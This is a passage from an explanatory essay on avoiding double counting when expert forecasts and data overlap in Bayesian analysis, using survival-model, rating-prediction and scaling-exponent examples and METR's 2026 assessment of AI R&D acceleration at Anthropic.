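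Cooney and White (2023), in *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, went part of the way when they reanalysed the leukaemia trial. They used a later version of the data, with some patients followed for almost three years, and kept only the doctors' answers about years four and five. Their formula was

posterior ∝ p(D|θ)·π₄(θ)·π₅(θ)·p(θ)

where π₄ and π₅ score each curve by how well its survival at years four and five matches the doctors' answers. The doctors had not seen the new follow-up. But the updated file still contained the first 18 months, which had shaped their answers, so some of the overlap remained.

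Before using the answers, Cooney and White checked that the doctors' pooled forecasts for years two and three were broadly consistent with the new results. They acknowledged that the doctors would probably have revised their opinions after seeing those results. A lab could do a similar check by asking experts to forecast several future runs, then comparing the first run's result with its forecast before relying on the rest.

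### Discounting the answers

Power priors reduce the influence of a source without removing it. Mikkola and colleagues list them among the ways to borrow from historical data. If D₀ is the older data and p₀ the prior before it, the analyst uses

p(θ) ∝ p(D₀|θ)^α·p₀(θ)

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, ten old runs count as five. The analyst can raise an elicited prior to a power in the same way, which divides the variance of a normal distribution by α.

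Choosing α is difficult. If the experts' answers contain no information beyond the runs, α should be zero. Even small values add up. If ten such answers each get an α of 0.1, together they count as one full answer, and the standard deviation is again 0.014. Setting α by how well the answers agree with the runs would be worse, because answers copied from the runs agree with them best.

A power prior also discounts private and shared evidence equally. The researcher who had seen private runs estimated 0.110 ± 0.014. With α = 0.5, this widens to 0.110 ± 0.020, and combining it with the analyst's runs gives 0.105 ± 0.014. The spread is right, but the centre is too close to 0.10 because the discount halved the weight of the private evidence.

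### Modelling the overlap

In principle, the analyst can remove only the shared part. *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes the general approach, which treats an expert's opinion as a piece of data with its own likelihood. If f is the answer and the expert has already seen D, the posterior is

p(θ|D,f) ∝ p(f|θ,D)·p(D|θ)·p(θ)

The first term is the probability of the expert's answer for each value of the parameters θ, given the runs D that the expert saw. If the expert only repeats what the runs imply, this probability is the same for every θ, and the answer has no effect. Leaving D out of this term causes double counting.

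*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of this on people. A program predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews of kitchen products, using 500 reviews as training data. Participants used sliders to judge how likely each of 70 words was to be useful for the predictions. For one group, the program set each slider to its own estimate from the training data, so these participants could see what the data suggested.

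Daee and colleagues divided each answer by the estimate the program showed, to recover what people knew independently. Suppose the program shows 70% and someone answers 77%. The odds rise from 2.3 to 3.3, so the person's own knowledge contributes a factor of 1.4. A program that treated the 77% as independent evidence would use a factor of 3.3 and count its own training data twice.

| Treatment of the answers from people who saw the estimates | Mean squared error on new reviews |
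|---|---|
| Ignored | 1.835 |
| Taken at face value | 1.744 |
| Divided by the estimate on display | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people in this group. Using their answers without the correction still gave better predictions than ignoring them, but double counting lost about a third of the possible gain.

The correction was probably too strong. In the group that saw no estimates, answers correlated at 0.33 with the program's estimates, presumably because the participants and the program had picked out the same useful words. After the correction, the correlation in the other group was about zero, so the division may have removed some real knowledge. The method also assumes that everyone used the estimates fully, but ten of the 22 said they had paid little attention to them. The correction still helped these ten, though less on average than it helped the others.

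For a scaling exponent with normal distributions, dividing means subtracting precisions, where precision is one over the variance. The researcher's 0.110 ± 0.014 has a precision of 5,000, and the shared runs have a precision of 2,500. Subtracting leaves 2,500, a standard deviation of 0.020, and the centre is

(5,000 × 0.110 − 2,500 × 0.100) / 2,500 = 0.120

This is exactly what the private runs showed. The researcher never had to reveal them.

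| Treatment of the researcher's answer | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.100 ± 0.020 |
| Treat it as independent of the runs | 0.107 ± 0.012 |
| Discount it with α = 0.5 | 0.105 ± 0.014 |
| Use it without the runs | 0.110 ± 0.014 |
| Divide out the shared runs | 0.110 ± 0.014 |

The last two rows agree because this researcher weights evidence perfectly. Real experts make mistakes in weighting evidence, and division is sensitive to those mistakes. Someone who has seen only the shared runs but overconfidently answers 0.10 ± 0.010 would appear to have private evidence with a standard deviation of 0.012. Someone who answers 0.10 ± 0.025 would appear to have negative evidence, which is impossible. The second person may have a good reason for doubt, such as an expected change of recipe, so the analyst should ask before correcting anything.

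When the analyst knows only roughly how much the evidence overlaps, a correlation r between the error in the expert's answer and the error in the runs may be enough. If both errors have standard deviation s, the earlier panel formula with two members gives a combined variance of s²(1 + r)/2. When s is 0.020, the combined standard deviation is 0.014 if r is 0, 0.017 if r is 0.5 and 0.019 if r is 0.8. For staff who have worked closely with the runs, an r near 0.8 seems the safest default.

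### When outsiders cannot see the overlap

These corrections all depend on knowing what the experts have seen. METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard that can be for an outsider. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and let it interview staff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes nearly ideal material for a scaling prior: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

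Most of this data remains private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

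The headline conclusion is about the pace of progress, not a scaling exponent, but it raises the same problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. One piece of evidence was public: scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

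Suppose an outside analyst fits the index scores and then adds METR's judgement as an independent expert opinion. If both ranges are 95% intervals and the errors are normal on a log scale, the combined estimate is 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.5. That range is narrower than METR's own, even though METR had already seen the index scores and much other evidence.

Dividing out the index scores doesn't work either. METR's judgement has a wider range than the index estimate, so subtracting the precisions gives a negative number. METR's range is probably wider because the index interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the index estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR took such doubts into account along with the private evidence, and an outsider can't separate the two.

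Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could have explained the data as a single jump with the release of Mythos. Private scores from internal models made that explanation hard to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Ignoring METR's range to avoid double counting would discard information that no outsider can get elsewhere, so it is more sensible to use that range in place of the index estimate.

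Even official documents can overlap in ways that are hard to trace. Anthropic shared a private version of its August report with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Brinsa, the public version put the acceleration due to AI at less than twofold, while METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from figures in the private version. An analyst who used the public report as data and consulted a METR evaluator as an expert would be combining two versions of the same document.

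The overlap also extends to people who never had access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, still called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that many people shortened their forecasts because of it. Anyone who surveys forecasters after 5 November 2026 will hear METR's conclusion many times from people who can't say how much of it depends on the public index.

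An analyst inside the lab is in a much better position, because the lab can record which results each researcher has seen and when. Anthropic showed METR forecasts for a future model, which suggests that labs already write down some of what they expect. If a lab records dated forecasts before each run starts, its analysts can use them as priors for that run without any correction.
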